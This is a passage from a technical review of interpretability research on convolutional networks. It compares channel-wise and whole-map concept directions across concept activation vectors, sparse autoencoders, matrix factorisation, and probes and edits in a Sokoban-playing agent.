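They also measured how little a vector's score changes when the image is mirrored, relative to the overall change in the activations. For classifiers, pooling raised this robustness from 0.989 to 0.995, where 1 means no change in score. This is expected, because mirroring mostly rearranges the columns of the map, and a uniform direction ignores their arrangement. High robustness is weak evidence of a good concept vector, since a random direction in 100,352 dimensions would have a robustness of about 0.997.

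Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues infer from the shares of evidence that the network probably encodes concepts in its channels rather than in combinations of channel and position. They allow that absolute positions could also matter, because equivariance is imperfect. The results fit this inference but don't require it. If the data are closed under shifts, pooling is the best choice for an object that could be anywhere, and 100 images are much better suited to fitting 2,048 weights than 100,352. Even if separate weights for each position could have captured something useful, the flattened classifiers may not have had enough examples to learn it. The largest training sets, with 250 images of each sort, still had only one image for about every 200 weights.

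### One channel direction or 49 for marking an object

The only figure that fell was the segmentation vectors' share of evidence inside the object. In this kind of training, the local score at a position depends only on the weights there, so the flattened version amounts to 49 separate classifiers, each with 2,048 weights and only 100 examples. The pooled version has a single channel direction, trained on all 4,900 positions from the same images.

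The single direction was much better by some measures, as one would expect. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used the segmentation vectors to classify whole images, pooling raised accuracy by almost ten points. It also made the vectors for different concepts more distinct, reducing the average cosine similarity between them from 0.336 to 0.055. Much of what the flattened vectors encoded was apparently common to all the concepts, perhaps that most positions don't contain the object.

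Yet the share of evidence inside the object fell, though only slightly, from 0.231 with 49 channel directions to 0.225 with one. The standard deviations were 0.006 and 0.005, so the difference may be chance. It could also be a real advantage of separate weights, which can learn that photographers tend to put objects near the middle.

The segmentation result is better evidence for channel directions than the results from channel totals, because the pooled segmentation vector has to mark the object at each position separately.

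Pooling made some kinds of vector less distinct. The average similarity between concepts rose from 0.206 to 0.362 for mean differences and from 0.057 to 0.150 for joint vectors. Some similarity is legitimate, since sinks and toilets do occur together, but these increases are still evidence that pooling isn't better in every respect.

### High accuracy without the concept

A classifier can be accurate without detecting the intended object. To demonstrate this, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained an ordinary flattened classifier for each concept. They then ran it on more images without the concept until they had 50 that it wrongly labelled as positive. For cars, these false positives included scenes with roads and buildings. They then trained a second classifier to distinguish the false positives from ordinary negatives.

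The second classifier was trained without examples of the concept. It still averaged 74% accuracy when tested on the concept, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifiers in the same experiment. Most of the ordinary classifiers' advantage over guessing could therefore have come from things that tend to appear with the object.

The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, while the most similar pair of different concepts, countertop and toilet, reached only 0.54. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary classifiers rely heavily on the same accompanying features. But they chose false positives that scored highly along the first vector and trained both classifiers on the same negatives, which made some similarity inevitable, so the 74% accuracy is the stronger evidence.

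Pooling can't prevent errors such as a car classifier detecting roads. If the camera turns, a road moves across the photograph just as a car does, so a uniform direction can detect roads as easily as cars. Better negative examples would help more, such as empty roads for a car classifier.

Pooling didn't completely stop classifiers from relying on a fixed place, although it should have. The flattened probes for "building" that responded to the upper corners of images seemed to be detecting sky. Pooled probes responded to the corners much less often, but some still did. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that a real sky detector should respond to the whole sky. They suspect that padding gives the corners distinctive channel values, which would let even a uniform direction pick them out.

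### Why shorter vectors agree better between training runs

Mikriukov and colleagues compared the conventions by training their channel-only, position-only and full vectors repeatedly and measuring how similar the results were for each. They used three image classifiers (ResNet-50, SqueezeNet and EfficientNet) and three object detectors (YOLO5, Faster R-CNN and SSD). For each concept, they ran training 15 times from different starting conditions, using 80 images of the concept for training and 20 for validation.

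Their measure of stability is the product of two averages. One is the F1 score, which is high if a classifier finds most of the positive images and raises few false alarms. The other is the cosine similarity between vectors from different runs. In the earliest YOLO5 layer that they tested, the results were:

| Vector | F1 score | Cosine similarity between runs | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel-only | 0.749 | 0.977 | 0.732 |
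| Position-only | 0.427 | 0.522 | 0.223 |
| Full | 0.576 | 0.346 | 0.199 |

Channel-only vectors were also the most stable overall, and Mikriukov and colleagues recommend them as the default. But most of the gap between channel-only and full vectors comes from the cosine similarity, which depends strongly on the number of weights when there are few images. The gap therefore doesn't show that the network stores its concepts in channels alone, regardless of position.

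A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each run finds the true direction plus independent noise in every weight, and the noise's squared length is e times that of the true direction. The directions from two runs will then have a cosine similarity of about 1/(1 + e), so a similarity of 0.346 corresponds to e = 1.89. If the true direction is the same at every position, averaging the weights over 49 positions divides e by 49 and raises the similarity to 0.96, with no change in the network or its representation of the concept.

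Noise at neighbouring positions is usually correlated, which makes the gain from averaging smaller, but early layers have many more than 49 positions to average over. The pooled vectors would still agree well if the true direction were only partly uniform across positions, because averaging would discard the non-uniform part along with the noise.

The starting weights can add to the disagreement. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a combination of the training activations, so the part of the starting weights at right angles to all of those activations never changes unless a penalty shrinks the weights. With a few hundred images and 100,352 weights, nearly all dimensions of the weight space are at right angles to the data.

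High agreement doesn't make a vector useful either. In the last ResNet-50 layer that Mikriukov and colleagues tested, the position-only vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.976 but an F1 score of only 0.423. Labelling every image as positive would have given an F1 score of about 0.5, since there were three concepts and about a third of the validation images should have been positive for each. The low F1 scores of position-only vectors do support one of the paper's conclusions, that the identity of the channels matters.

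The F1 scores give a fairer comparison between channel-only and full vectors, and the results are mixed. Channel-only vectors did much better in parts of the object detectors, scoring 0.909 against 0.636 in one SSD layer. In ResNet-50, full vectors scored higher in all seven layers, by about 0.05 in the earliest layer but only 0.01 in the fourth. With 20 positive validation images, missing one more lowers the F1 score by roughly 0.025, so the smaller margins amount to less than one image per run.

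The training images may explain why detectors and classifiers differed. For the detectors, Mikriukov and colleagues cut out patches that showed heads, torsos and legs, and pasted one to five of them onto random noise. These images have no sky at the top or ground at the bottom, so learning separate weights for each position has little benefit. For the classifiers, they used photographs of stripes, zigzags and dots, whose composition could provide some clues. Because they changed the type of network and the type of image together, we can't tell which caused the difference.

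They also tried 20, 40 and 60 training images per concept. More images helped, but in most cases 80 were only slightly better than 40 or 60. This range is too narrow to show whether full vectors would catch up with enough data.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied more precisely how the number of images affects the noise. They kept the concept images fixed and drew N random images as negatives. They proved that, under mild conditions, the total variance of the weights falls in proportion to 1/N. In an intermediate layer of ResNet-50, the measured variance followed 7.71/N + 0.10 for logistic regression and 7.24/N + 0.01 for mean differences. Increasing N from 10 to 100 therefore reduces the variance from about 0.87 to 0.18 for logistic regression, and from about 0.73 to 0.08 for mean differences.

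In the simple model above, averaging over 49 positions reduces the noise as much as having 49 times as many images. This is a good practical reason to pool, especially when an expert has to label the concept images. But it concerns only how many images are needed to find a direction, and would hold even if the network treated some positions differently.

### Hot spots in a single vector

A flattened vector has one advantage over a pooled one, which is that we can look at how its weights vary over the image. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, reshaped each vector into a grid and computed the length of the channel direction at each position. They call these lengths spatial norms. For a vector with weights v_(c,h,w), the norm at row h and column w is

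n_(h,w) = √(Σ_c v_(c,h,w)²)

The located direction from earlier has (4, 8) at one position of the ring and zeros elsewhere, so its norms are about 8.9, 0, 0 and 0. The uniform direction has (1, 2) at every position, so its norms are all about 2.2.

Nicolson and colleagues tested the method on Elements, a dataset they created. Each image contains four objects that vary in colour, shape, texture, size and position. Because they generated the images themselves, they knew which properties defined each class and could restrict any property to one part of the image. They trained small convolutional networks on these images and computed 30 vectors for each concept.

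When red objects could appear anywhere, the average norms for "red" were about the same across the map. When the positive images had red objects only on the left, the norms were high there and close to zero elsewhere. The vector for "red on the left" therefore reflects the choice of training images. It isn't evidence that the network has a separate concept for red things on the left, because the channel direction could be the same on both sides.

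For "striped" in ResNet-50, the norms averaged over 30 vectors were uniform across positions, but each vector had its own pattern of high and low norms. All 30 used the same striped images but different random negatives. One set of negatives might have more bright objects at the top left than the striped images do, and a flattened classifier can use this difference to separate the two sets. Another set will differ from the striped images somewhere else, so the patterns even out in the average. If two vectors have norms of 3 and 1 at one position and 1 and 3 at another, the average is 2 at both.

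A hot spot in one corner of a single flattened CAV is therefore not enough evidence that the concept is tied to that corner. Repeating the training with new negatives is an easy check, but it doesn't remove peculiarities of the positive images, because every run shares them.

Uniform norms also don't imply that the channel direction is the same at every position. A whole-map direction with weights (1, 2) in the left column and (−1, −2) in the right has the same norm everywhere, but its channel directions in the two columns are opposite. Averaging the norms over many runs doesn't help. Norms are never negative, so noise raises their average at every position instead of cancelling out, and even vectors of pure noise would have uniform average norms. Averaging the vectors themselves and then comparing the channel directions at different positions would be more informative.

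Spatial norms are still useful when a concept has an expected location. Nicolson and colleagues applied them to a ResNet-50 they had trained to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. The norms for medical concepts such as irregular streaks were highest in the centre, because the lesion is in the middle of the photographs in this dataset. The norms for "dark corners", a concept for images in which a circular aperture leaves the corners black, were high in the corners in earlier layers. A uniform direction could detect this concept only if the network had already given dark areas in the corners their own channel values.

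The norms for "dark borders", which are blacked-out rectangles in the image, were high mainly at the top. Nicolson and colleagues suspected the training images were biased, so they flipped them at random and retrained the vectors. Accuracy improved, but the norms became only slightly more even. They concluded that the network itself encodes dark borders asymmetrically. This is plausible, since sharing a kernel across positions makes a network roughly equivariant to shifts but not to flips.

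### Whether the network uses the concept, and where

Accuracy on new images shows that a linear readout can decode a concept from a layer, and the number of images and weights it needs shows how efficiently. Neither shows whether the rest of the network uses the concept. Kim and colleagues' sensitivity test gives better evidence of this because it measures how often a small step along a CAV raises the score for a class. With flattened activations, it can also test whether the effect depends on position.

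If g_p is the gradient of the class score with respect to the channel vector at position p, a small step along a whole-map direction with components v_p changes the score in proportion to Σ_p g_p · v_p. A uniform direction has the same v_p at every position, so its effect depends only on the sum of the gradients. With the flattened head from the earlier example, adding (1, 2) at each of the four positions separately changes the score by 5, 5, 0 and −5. Adding it at all four changes the score by 5, and this total does not show that the concept counts against the class at the last position.

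Nicolson and colleagues used this idea to detect a position-dependent class. They trained a network on a version of Elements with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, the sensitivity scores were high for "striped" and "striped on the left", but the scores for "striped on the right" often didn't differ significantly from those of vectors trained on random images. The network's response to stripes therefore depended on their position, as the class definition requires.

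This network averages each channel over all positions after its last convolution, so information such as "on the left" can affect the class scores only if the convolutions have converted it into channel values. A whole-map direction in an earlier layer can reveal a dependence on position that the pooled channels carry in a different form.

For some concepts, the test also gave different results in the middle and at the edges of real photographs. Nicolson and colleagues trained one vector for each region by greying out the other region in the training images. Because the training images differed, the two vectors could differ in channel direction as well as location. A cleaner test would shift one vector's weights to another part of the map and measure the sensitivity again.

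Even a sensitivity test can be hard to interpret. In another version of Elements, triangles were the only shape that could be red. Nicolson and colleagues found that the vectors for "red" and "triangle" had become similar, and that the class "striped triangles" appeared sensitive to red. Because the network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, they considered it unlikely that the network used red, and attributed the apparent sensitivity to the similarity of the vectors. But since only triangles were red, the network could have used red as extra evidence for a triangle without making any mistakes. Showing it a red striped square would help distinguish the two explanations.

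Sensitivity can also differ between layers where a concept is equally easy to decode. In ResNet-50, linear classifiers for "striped" were more than 96% accurate in every layer that Nicolson and colleagues tested, but moving activations along the "striped" vector raised the scores for tiger and leopard only in a late layer.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues ran the sensitivity test for "dog" on all 1,000 ResNet-50 classes. Steps along their dog vectors raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, against roughly 50% for most other classes. After pooling, results differed much less between training methods, and the effects on related animals such as primates were weaker. Pooling therefore seems to make the test depend less on the training method, though the pooled test can't show differences between positions.

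More training images won't always make the test more reliable. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the sensitivity scores often levelled off as they added random images, even while the vectors themselves became more stable. The score is the fraction of images for which the effect is positive, and an effect near zero can change sign after a tiny change in the vector. Averaging the scores from several runs works better, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

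The best vector for detecting a concept may also be the wrong one for testing whether the network uses it. Pahde and colleagues created pairs of images that differed only in an artificial feature, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion. The difference between a pair's activations is a writing direction for the feature. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, and on three datasets, the mean difference between classes was closer to this direction than a linear classifier's weights were. The classifier was better than the mean difference at distinguishing images with the feature from images without it, as expected of a reading direction.

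They then trained each network further with a penalty on its sensitivity along the vector, to make it ignore the timestamp. They measured how much of the evidence for VGG16's answers came from the timestamp by tracing the answers back to the pixels. The share was 62% after the same training without a penalty. Vectors from four kinds of linear classifier reduced it to between 54% and 60%, and the mean difference reduced it to 26%. In ResNet-18, however, even the mean difference reduced the share only from 30% to 28%.

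## Concept directions found without labels

A CAV can only test a concept that someone has thought to label. Other methods start from unlabelled activations and look for a set of vectors, called a dictionary, whose weighted sums reproduce the activations. Researchers then name the vectors by looking at the images that activate them most. These methods learn the vectors' values from the activations, but researchers assume their form by choosing beforehand whether they are channel directions or whole-map directions.

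### One set of activations, two tables

Matrix factorisation approximates a table V, which has one sample per row, as a product SP. P is a dictionary with one vector per row, and S is a table of scores, so each sample is roughly a sum of dictionary vectors weighted by its scores. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires every entry of S and P to be zero or positive, so the vectors cannot cancel each other out. PCA also allows negative values. Clustering is stricter than either because it gives each sample a score of 1 for one vector and 0 for all others.

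A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns a dictionary of vectors d_i. For an activation vector x, its encoder computes a score f_i(x) = max(0, e_i · x + b_i) for each feature i, and its decoder approximates x as b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i. Training penalises approximation errors, and it also penalises large scores so that only a few features are active at once. The dictionary usually has more vectors than x has entries. In the terms used earlier, e_i is a reading direction and d_i is a writing direction.

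For feature maps, one has to decide what counts as a sample. With 1,000 images and ResNet-50's last map, the choices are:

| | Each position is a sample | Each image is a sample |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 49,000 | 1,000 |
| Numbers per sample | 2,048 | 100,352 |
| Weights in a dictionary of 20 vectors | 40,960 | 2,007,040 |

Both tables contain the same 100,352,000 numbers. The 49,000 single-position samples far outnumber their 2,048 dimensions, although they aren't independent, because neighbouring positions depend on overlapping patches of the image. With one sample per image, there are about a hundred times more dimensions than samples. A dictionary made of the 1,000 flattened maps would reproduce that table perfectly without identifying any concepts.

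A method that uses the first table can't find a pattern across positions, even if the network uses one. Shuffling the positions within each image only reorders the table's rows, so the dictionary stays the same.

### Directions shared by all positions

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) ran a million photographs through InceptionV1, an image classifier, and recorded the channel vector at one random position in each. It arranged the vectors on a plane with similar ones close together, divided the plane into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell, and generated an image to illustrate each average. In a middle layer, the plane had regions for animal heads, fur, legs, ground, water, text, people and fruit. Sand and water were separate in this layer but seemed to merge in a later one.

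Along one path through the atlas, the generated images went from a single person to a crowd, so a channel vector at one position can reflect a fairly large scene. However, a path on a two-dimensional plot needn't be a straight line in the original activation space. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) used the same sampling method and noted that always taking the centre position would favour whatever usually appears in the middle of photographs.

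Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, gave a reason for treating positions as samples. Convolutional layers share their weights, so the channel vectors at different positions describe different parts of the image in the same way. Their method, ICE, factorises ResNet-50's last map for one class at a time. If U is the part of the map that the dictionary misses, and W and b are the class's weights and threshold term, the class score is

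mean(S) P W + mean(U) W + b

where the means are over positions. The importance of each concept is its entry in PW, which is the same for every image and position.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much the dictionary loses by replacing the map with its reconstruction and comparing the network's outputs. With 5 to 50 concepts, PCA preserved the outputs best, NMF came close and clustering did worst. In experiments with people, the NMF concepts were the easiest to interpret. Comparing outputs doesn't show whether a channel vector is the right unit, because ResNet-50 averages this map over positions, so a reconstruction that put every concept in the wrong place would do just as well.

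Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) objected in *CRAFT* that ICE treats grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. This seems mistaken, because if the two patches have the same channel vector, ICE uses the same dictionary vector for both, and only the positions of the scores differ. The objection would apply to a dictionary of whole-map directions, or to a network whose padding or context gives grass a different channel vector at the top.

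CRAFT takes random crops of the photographs, enlarges them, averages each channel's activations over each crop, and applies NMF to the averages. Its vectors also have one weight per channel, but each sample now represents a patch of the photograph. For images that ResNet-50 classified as chain saws, the concepts seemed to be the engine, the blade, heads, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks. When a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that score highest for it and factorises their activations in an earlier layer. Because CRAFT averages over each crop, it can't show whether a concept is contained in one channel vector or spread over several.

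SAEs can separate concepts that share channels. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained them on channel vectors from ten positions per image, favoring positions with large activations. Researchers had already found channels in InceptionV1 that detect curves at different orientations, with gaps between some orientations. Several SAE features filled these gaps. Another channel responded to curves in two very different orientations, and the SAE split it mainly into one feature for each orientation and one for both. With a stronger sparsity penalty, the combined feature weakened and the separate ones grew. Gorton presents these results as examples and does not systematically count how many features are interpretable.

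Gorton's first InceptionV1 dictionaries missed parts of features because each was trained on too small a unit, a single branch. The network divides its channels into branches with different kernel sizes, and Gorton had expected each feature to stay within one branch. In a later dictionary for all the branches of one layer, even the most specialised feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5 × 5 branch. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, reported that the 5 × 5 branches of the next five layers are specialised too.

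These methods assume a channel-sized unit, but they could still have revealed that the network treats positions differently. If dogs at the top and bottom of the image had unrelated channel vectors, a good dictionary would need two dog features, each active in only one part of the map. Checking where each feature is active can therefore help detect such differences. The activation atlas excluded positions near the edges, where these differences are most likely.

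### One direction with two meanings

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a network that plays CoinRun, a platform game in which the player avoids buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin. They applied NMF to the third of five convolutional layers, with one row for each position in each game frame, including positions at the edges. Some directions detected coins, buzzsaws or the ends of platforms, and others responded to the edges of the screen.

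A few directions detected unrelated things at different positions in the image. The game shows the player's velocity as two shaded squares in the top left corner. The direction for coins, for example, also responded strongly to the horizontal velocity square when it was white, meaning the player was moving right at full speed. Hilton and colleagues therefore made a separate set of example images for each position.

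This is consistent with translation equivariance. The convolutions may respond to coins and white squares wherever they appear, but the velocity squares appear only in the corner, so the dense layers can use the same response differently there. To say what the response means, we need both the channel direction and the position, as in a located direction. Photographs have no such fixed display, so the problem is probably less common in image classifiers.

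Hilton and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these directions. To find directions that matter to it, they applied NMF to estimates of how much each activation contributed to the network's prediction of success. They then removed the buzzsaw direction v from the input to the next layer by replacing the channel vector x at every position with

x − (v · x / ‖v‖²) v

For instance, removing (1, 2) from the channel vector (2, 5) leaves (−0.4, 0.2), which scores zero along (1, 2).

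After the edit, the agent failed 12.76% of levels because of buzzsaws, up from 0.37%, while failures due to left-moving enemies stayed at 0.16%. This is good evidence that a single channel direction carries information the network uses to avoid buzzsaws. The direction doesn't carry all of that information, since making the buzzsaws invisible raised the failure rate to 32.20%. The edit applied to the whole map at once, so it doesn't show whether the direction matters equally at every position.

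### Learning how to read and write a concept

NMF returns one vector per concept, although reading and writing may need different ones. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, learn both without labels. They model the channel vector at position p as

x_p = Σ_i α_(p,i) s_i + Σ_j β_(p,j) d_j + c

where s_i is the writing direction of concept i, α_(p,i) is the strength of the concept, the d_j are distracting influences with strengths β_(p,j), and c is a constant. A reading direction w_i should give 1 for s_i and 0 for the distractors. Its score, z_(p,i) = w_i · x_p, then allows them to estimate the writing direction as

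cov(x_p, z_(p,i)) / var(z_(p,i))

In the earlier example, the wheel's writing direction is (1, 1), the light's is (0, 1), and the reading direction is (1, 0), so the score equals the strength of the wheel. If wheels and light vary independently, both channels' covariances with the score equal the score's variance. Dividing them by that variance gives (1, 1), the correct writing direction. If bright scenes contained more wheels, the estimate would also include some of the light's writing direction.

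Doumanoglou and colleagues find the reading directions by grouping channel vectors so that each vector belongs to only a few groups. They also use the later layers of the network, favouring directions for which uncertainty about a concept coincides with uncertainty in the network's prediction. The method recovered the true pairs in artificial data, and on real networks its concepts often scored substantially better on interpretability measures than those from PCA or NMF.

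The reading and writing directions together can be used to map how much a concept contributes to a class at each position. The contribution is the local reading score multiplied by a fixed coefficient for the writing direction's effect on the class. This suits a network that averages over positions before classifying, but not one that flattens the feature map instead.

### Why whole-map dictionaries need copies

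In the earlier example of a single box on a ring of four positions, a dictionary of channel vectors needs only the vector (1, 2), and the scores show where the box is. A sparse whole-map dictionary would store four copies of the box, one for each position. Each map then needs only one score, and no smaller set of vectors could reproduce all four maps.

For 2,000 concepts that can each appear anywhere on ResNet-50's last map, a whole-map dictionary would need a copy of each concept at each of the 49 positions. That makes 98,000 vectors with about 9.8 billion weights in total. A dictionary of channel vectors would need about 4.1 million weights, 2,401 times fewer. Each whole-map copy would also be trained on only about one forty-ninth of the examples. A smaller whole-map dictionary would have to merge positions or leave out concepts. Copies are unnecessary only for things that stay in one place,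 like the velocity squares in CoinRun.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues describe a similar problem in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) for concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature. An SAE can represent all the values with a small group of vectors that are active together, or it can "tile" the range with features that each cover a small part. In language models, the researchers found an inefficient mixture of the two. An SAE can't use a small group for a moving box, because the box's maps span as many dimensions as there are positions.

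One could avoid the copies without restricting each concept to a single position. In a convolutional dictionary, each vector d_i covers a K × K patch and can be placed anywhere:

x ≈ Σ_i Σ_p f_(i,p) T_p d_i

Here T_p shifts the vector to position p, and f_(i,p) is its score there. With K = 1, this is the usual dictionary of channel vectors. With K = 3, the dictionary can represent a box that changes nine neighbouring channel vectors and still store the pattern only once.

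### Fixed scores and transformed features

Rotation multiplies features in the same way and has been studied more directly. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), Gorton trained a dictionary on InceptionV1 activations for 32 versions of each image: 16 rotations and their mirror images. The method follows one point of the image through all 32 versions. The encoder receives only the original channel vector, but the decoder must reproduce all 32, so each dictionary vector has 32 blocks, one per version. The blocks repeat after half a turn for a line feature but only after a full turn for a curve.

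When Gorton plotted the new features by similarity, they formed clearer families than an ordinary SAE's features did. Part of this improvement may come from the similarity measure, which ignored differences in orientation for the new features but not for the ordinary SAE's.

We could use the same method for shifts. If a network were exactly equivariant, the channel vector at the tracked point would be the same in every shifted image, and all the blocks would be equal. Differences between blocks would show which features depend on position.

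Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, build symmetry into the linear representation hypothesis itself. They start from the usual sum of feature vectors, ψ(x) = Σ_i z_i(x) D_i, where z_i(x) is the strength of feature i in image x. For a transformation g, such as a quarter turn, they propose

ψ(gx) = Σ_i z_i(x) ρ(g) D_i

where ρ(g) is a matrix that depends on the transformation but not the image. The strengths stay fixed and the feature vectors transform. An ordinary SAE would need separate vectors for an upright and a sideways triangle, while this version needs one vector and a matrix that turns it.

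Their SAE learns to give all rotated versions of an image the same scores and to reconstruct the activations for a standard orientation. They separately train a matrix M so that M^p ψ(x) approximates the activations after p quarter turns.

In the toy model, 16-dimensional activations contained 8 to 32 known features, and a known matrix transformed them. When there were many features, the new SAEs recovered the true vectors better than ordinary SAEs did, but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

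The second experiment used images with one shape in each quadrant and three networks: a convolutional autoencoder, a fully connected autoencoder and a pretrained vision transformer. The learned matrices explained between 97.2% and 99.8% of the variance in the activations of transformed images. Assuming that a quarter turn leaves the activations unchanged explained 17.6% of the variance for the convolutional network and 95.0% for the transformer, so the learned matrix made a much larger difference for the convolutional network. The learned matrices explained about 94–95% of the variance in a network trained on images of galaxies and 88–89% in one trained on images of blood cells.

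The features were also more useful for most classification tasks. In one setting, with rotations and flips and eight features active at a time, Erdogan and Lucic trained classifiers on reconstructions from 16 selected features. The F1 score for recognising a shape in a given orientation was 0.553 with a wide ordinary SAE and up to 0.836 with the new SAEs. In the same setting, the wide SAE was better for recognising a shape in a given quadrant, with a score of 0.639 against at most 0.599.

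These experiments don't show whether channel directions or whole-map directions are the better unit. The shapes network's last convolution has a kernel as large as its 16 × 16 input map, so it produces 256 numbers per image, each the readout of a whole-map direction. For the galaxies, Erdogan and Lucic used the channel vector at each position. They tested only rotations and flips, not shifts.

For shifts on a grid that wraps round, nobody would need to learn the matrix ρ(g), because it moves every channel vector to its new position. A whole-map dictionary could store the box at one reference position and shift it as required. This removes the copies if there is only one box, but not if there are two that move independently. On the ring of four, the boxes may be next to each other or on opposite sides, and no shift turns one arrangement into the other. If the first box is always at position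 0 in the reference version, the second can be at position 1 or 2, so the dictionary again needs a box vector at each of these positions.

A convolutional dictionary handles both arrangements with one vector because each box has its own score at its own position. When the image shifts, the scores shift with it and the dictionary stays the same. For shifts, this seems a better form of the hypothesis than one in which the scores stay fixed. It also needs no reference position, which is hard to define for a blank or evenly textured image.

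### What good reconstruction can support

Accurate reconstruction is weak evidence for either unit. A dictionary with one vector for every channel at every position would reproduce any feature map perfectly, and so would a complete set of waves or random independent directions. Sparsity rules out some of these dictionaries, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining features correspond to anything the network uses.

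*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* summarises a master's project at the University of Cape Town on a network that plays a maze game, in which it must collect coloured keys and a gem. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the channel vectors of two layers explained nearly 100% of the variance. With their reconstructions in place, the agent performed at 99.6% of its original level for one layer and 102% for the other. Yet the SAEs revealed no more interpretable structure than the original channels. Increasing a single SAE feature at one position could still send the agent to several objects, depending on the size of the increase.

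Erdogan and Lucic compared three training methods and found that the one with the most accurate reconstructions of galaxy activations gave the worst features for classifying galaxies. They suggest that sparse autoencoders can achieve accurate reconstructions by using vectors that help to reproduce many inputs but match none of the true features.

Reconstruction would be more informative if both kinds of dictionary were fitted to the same layer, with equal numbers of weights and of active features per image, and tested on new and shifted images, which none of these studies does. If the whole-map dictionary did better, patterns across positions would probably matter. If its vectors were shifted copies of one another, a convolutional dictionary could replace them, and varying the width of its filters would show whether one channel vector is enough.

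## Probes and edits in networks that play grid and board games

Researchers have tested whether one channel vector is enough to represent each labelled concept in networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto target squares in a grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable, and planning ahead helps.

Sokoban avoids two complications of photographs, because every object fills exactly one square and the networks in these studies never shrink the feature map. Each position in the map therefore corresponds to one square of the board.

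### A network that keeps the layout of the board

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) agent. It learned by trial and error from rewards for solving levels, and nobody programmed it to plan. The board has 8 × 8 squares with four boxes and four targets. For each square, the input has seven numbers, one of which is 1 to show what the square contains.

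Before each move, the network runs its three convolutional layers three times. Each layer has 3 × 3 kernels, 32 channels and a memory that it carries over from one move to the next. The memory is a feature map with 8 × 8 positions and 32 channels, so a whole-map direction in it has 2,048 weights and a channel direction has 32. After training, the agent solved 97.3% of levels it hadn't seen.

The network is only roughly equivariant, because its convolutions pad the border with zeros and each layer also receives the mean and maximum of its own channels over the board, through weights that can differ from square to square. These pooled values carry information across the board in one step, so the channel vector at any square can depend on every other square. The probing experiments therefore test whether the information about a square ends up at that square, not how much of the board influences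 a channel vector.

### Reading the plan one square at a time

Bush and colleagues probed for two concepts, each with five possible labels per square. One is the direction in which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't. The other is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't push one. Both depend on what the agent does later, so nobody can read the labels off the current board.

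A 1 × 1 probe applies the same channel directions at every square, one for each label, and has 160 weights in total. A 3 × 3 probe also reads the eight neighbouring squares and has 1,440 weights. Translation equivariance doesn't determine how many squares a shared readout should cover, so comparing the two probes tests this empirically. As a baseline, Bush and colleagues trained the same probes on the raw board.

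They scored each probe with the F1 measure for each label and averaged over the five labels, because "never" is by far the most common. Their figures for the separate labels give these averages:

| Input to the probe | Agent's step, 1 × 1 | Agent's step, 3 × 3 | Box push, 1 × 1 | Box push, 3 × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw board | 0.226 | 0.462 | 0.254 | 0.523 |
| Layer 1 | 0.802 | 0.885 | 0.868 | 0.937 |
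| Layer 2 | 0.856 | 0.889 | 0.935 | 0.947 |
| Layer 3 | 0.852 | 0.896 | 0.874 | 0.939 |

On the raw board, the wider probe gains 0.24 for the agent's steps and 0.27 for box pushes, since the best move at a square depends on the walls and boxes around it. In the network's layers it gains only 0.01 to 0.08. Bush and colleagues also tried 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 probes, and their gains were also small compared with those on the raw board. They concluded that the agent stores its plan for a square at that square, not across its neighbours.

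The conclusion seems right, but comparing the gains is weaker evidence for it than it appears, because a probe that already scores 0.87 has little room to improve. In layers 1 and 3, the 3 × 3 probe for box pushes closes about 52% of the remaining gap to a perfect score, compared with 36% on the raw board. In layer 2 it closes only 19%. The 1 × 1 probes' scores are better evidence. These probes use the 32 numbers at one square to predict moves that may be dozens of steps away, and they do far better than a 3 × 3 probe on the raw board.

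Neighbouring squares could also help a probe when every square stores its own plan. If the agent will push a box right off one square, the box lands on the next, so the two squares' labels are related. A wider probe can therefore use the neighbours when the channel vector at one square is ambiguous.

### Adding the same vector at chosen squares

To test whether the agent uses this information, Bush and colleagues added the probes' vectors to its memory. If w is the channel direction for a label such as "up", the edit replaces the channel vector g at a chosen square with g + w. As in Kim and colleagues' sensitivity test, a vector trained to detect a concept in the network's activations is also used to change them.

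The test levels have a short route and a long one, and without the edit the agent takes the short route. The edit adds the "never" vector at squares along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. It succeeds if the agent then solves the level by the long route, which means walking that route in one set of levels and pushing a box along it in the other. The baseline uses random vectors of similar length.

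| Layer | Agent's route | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

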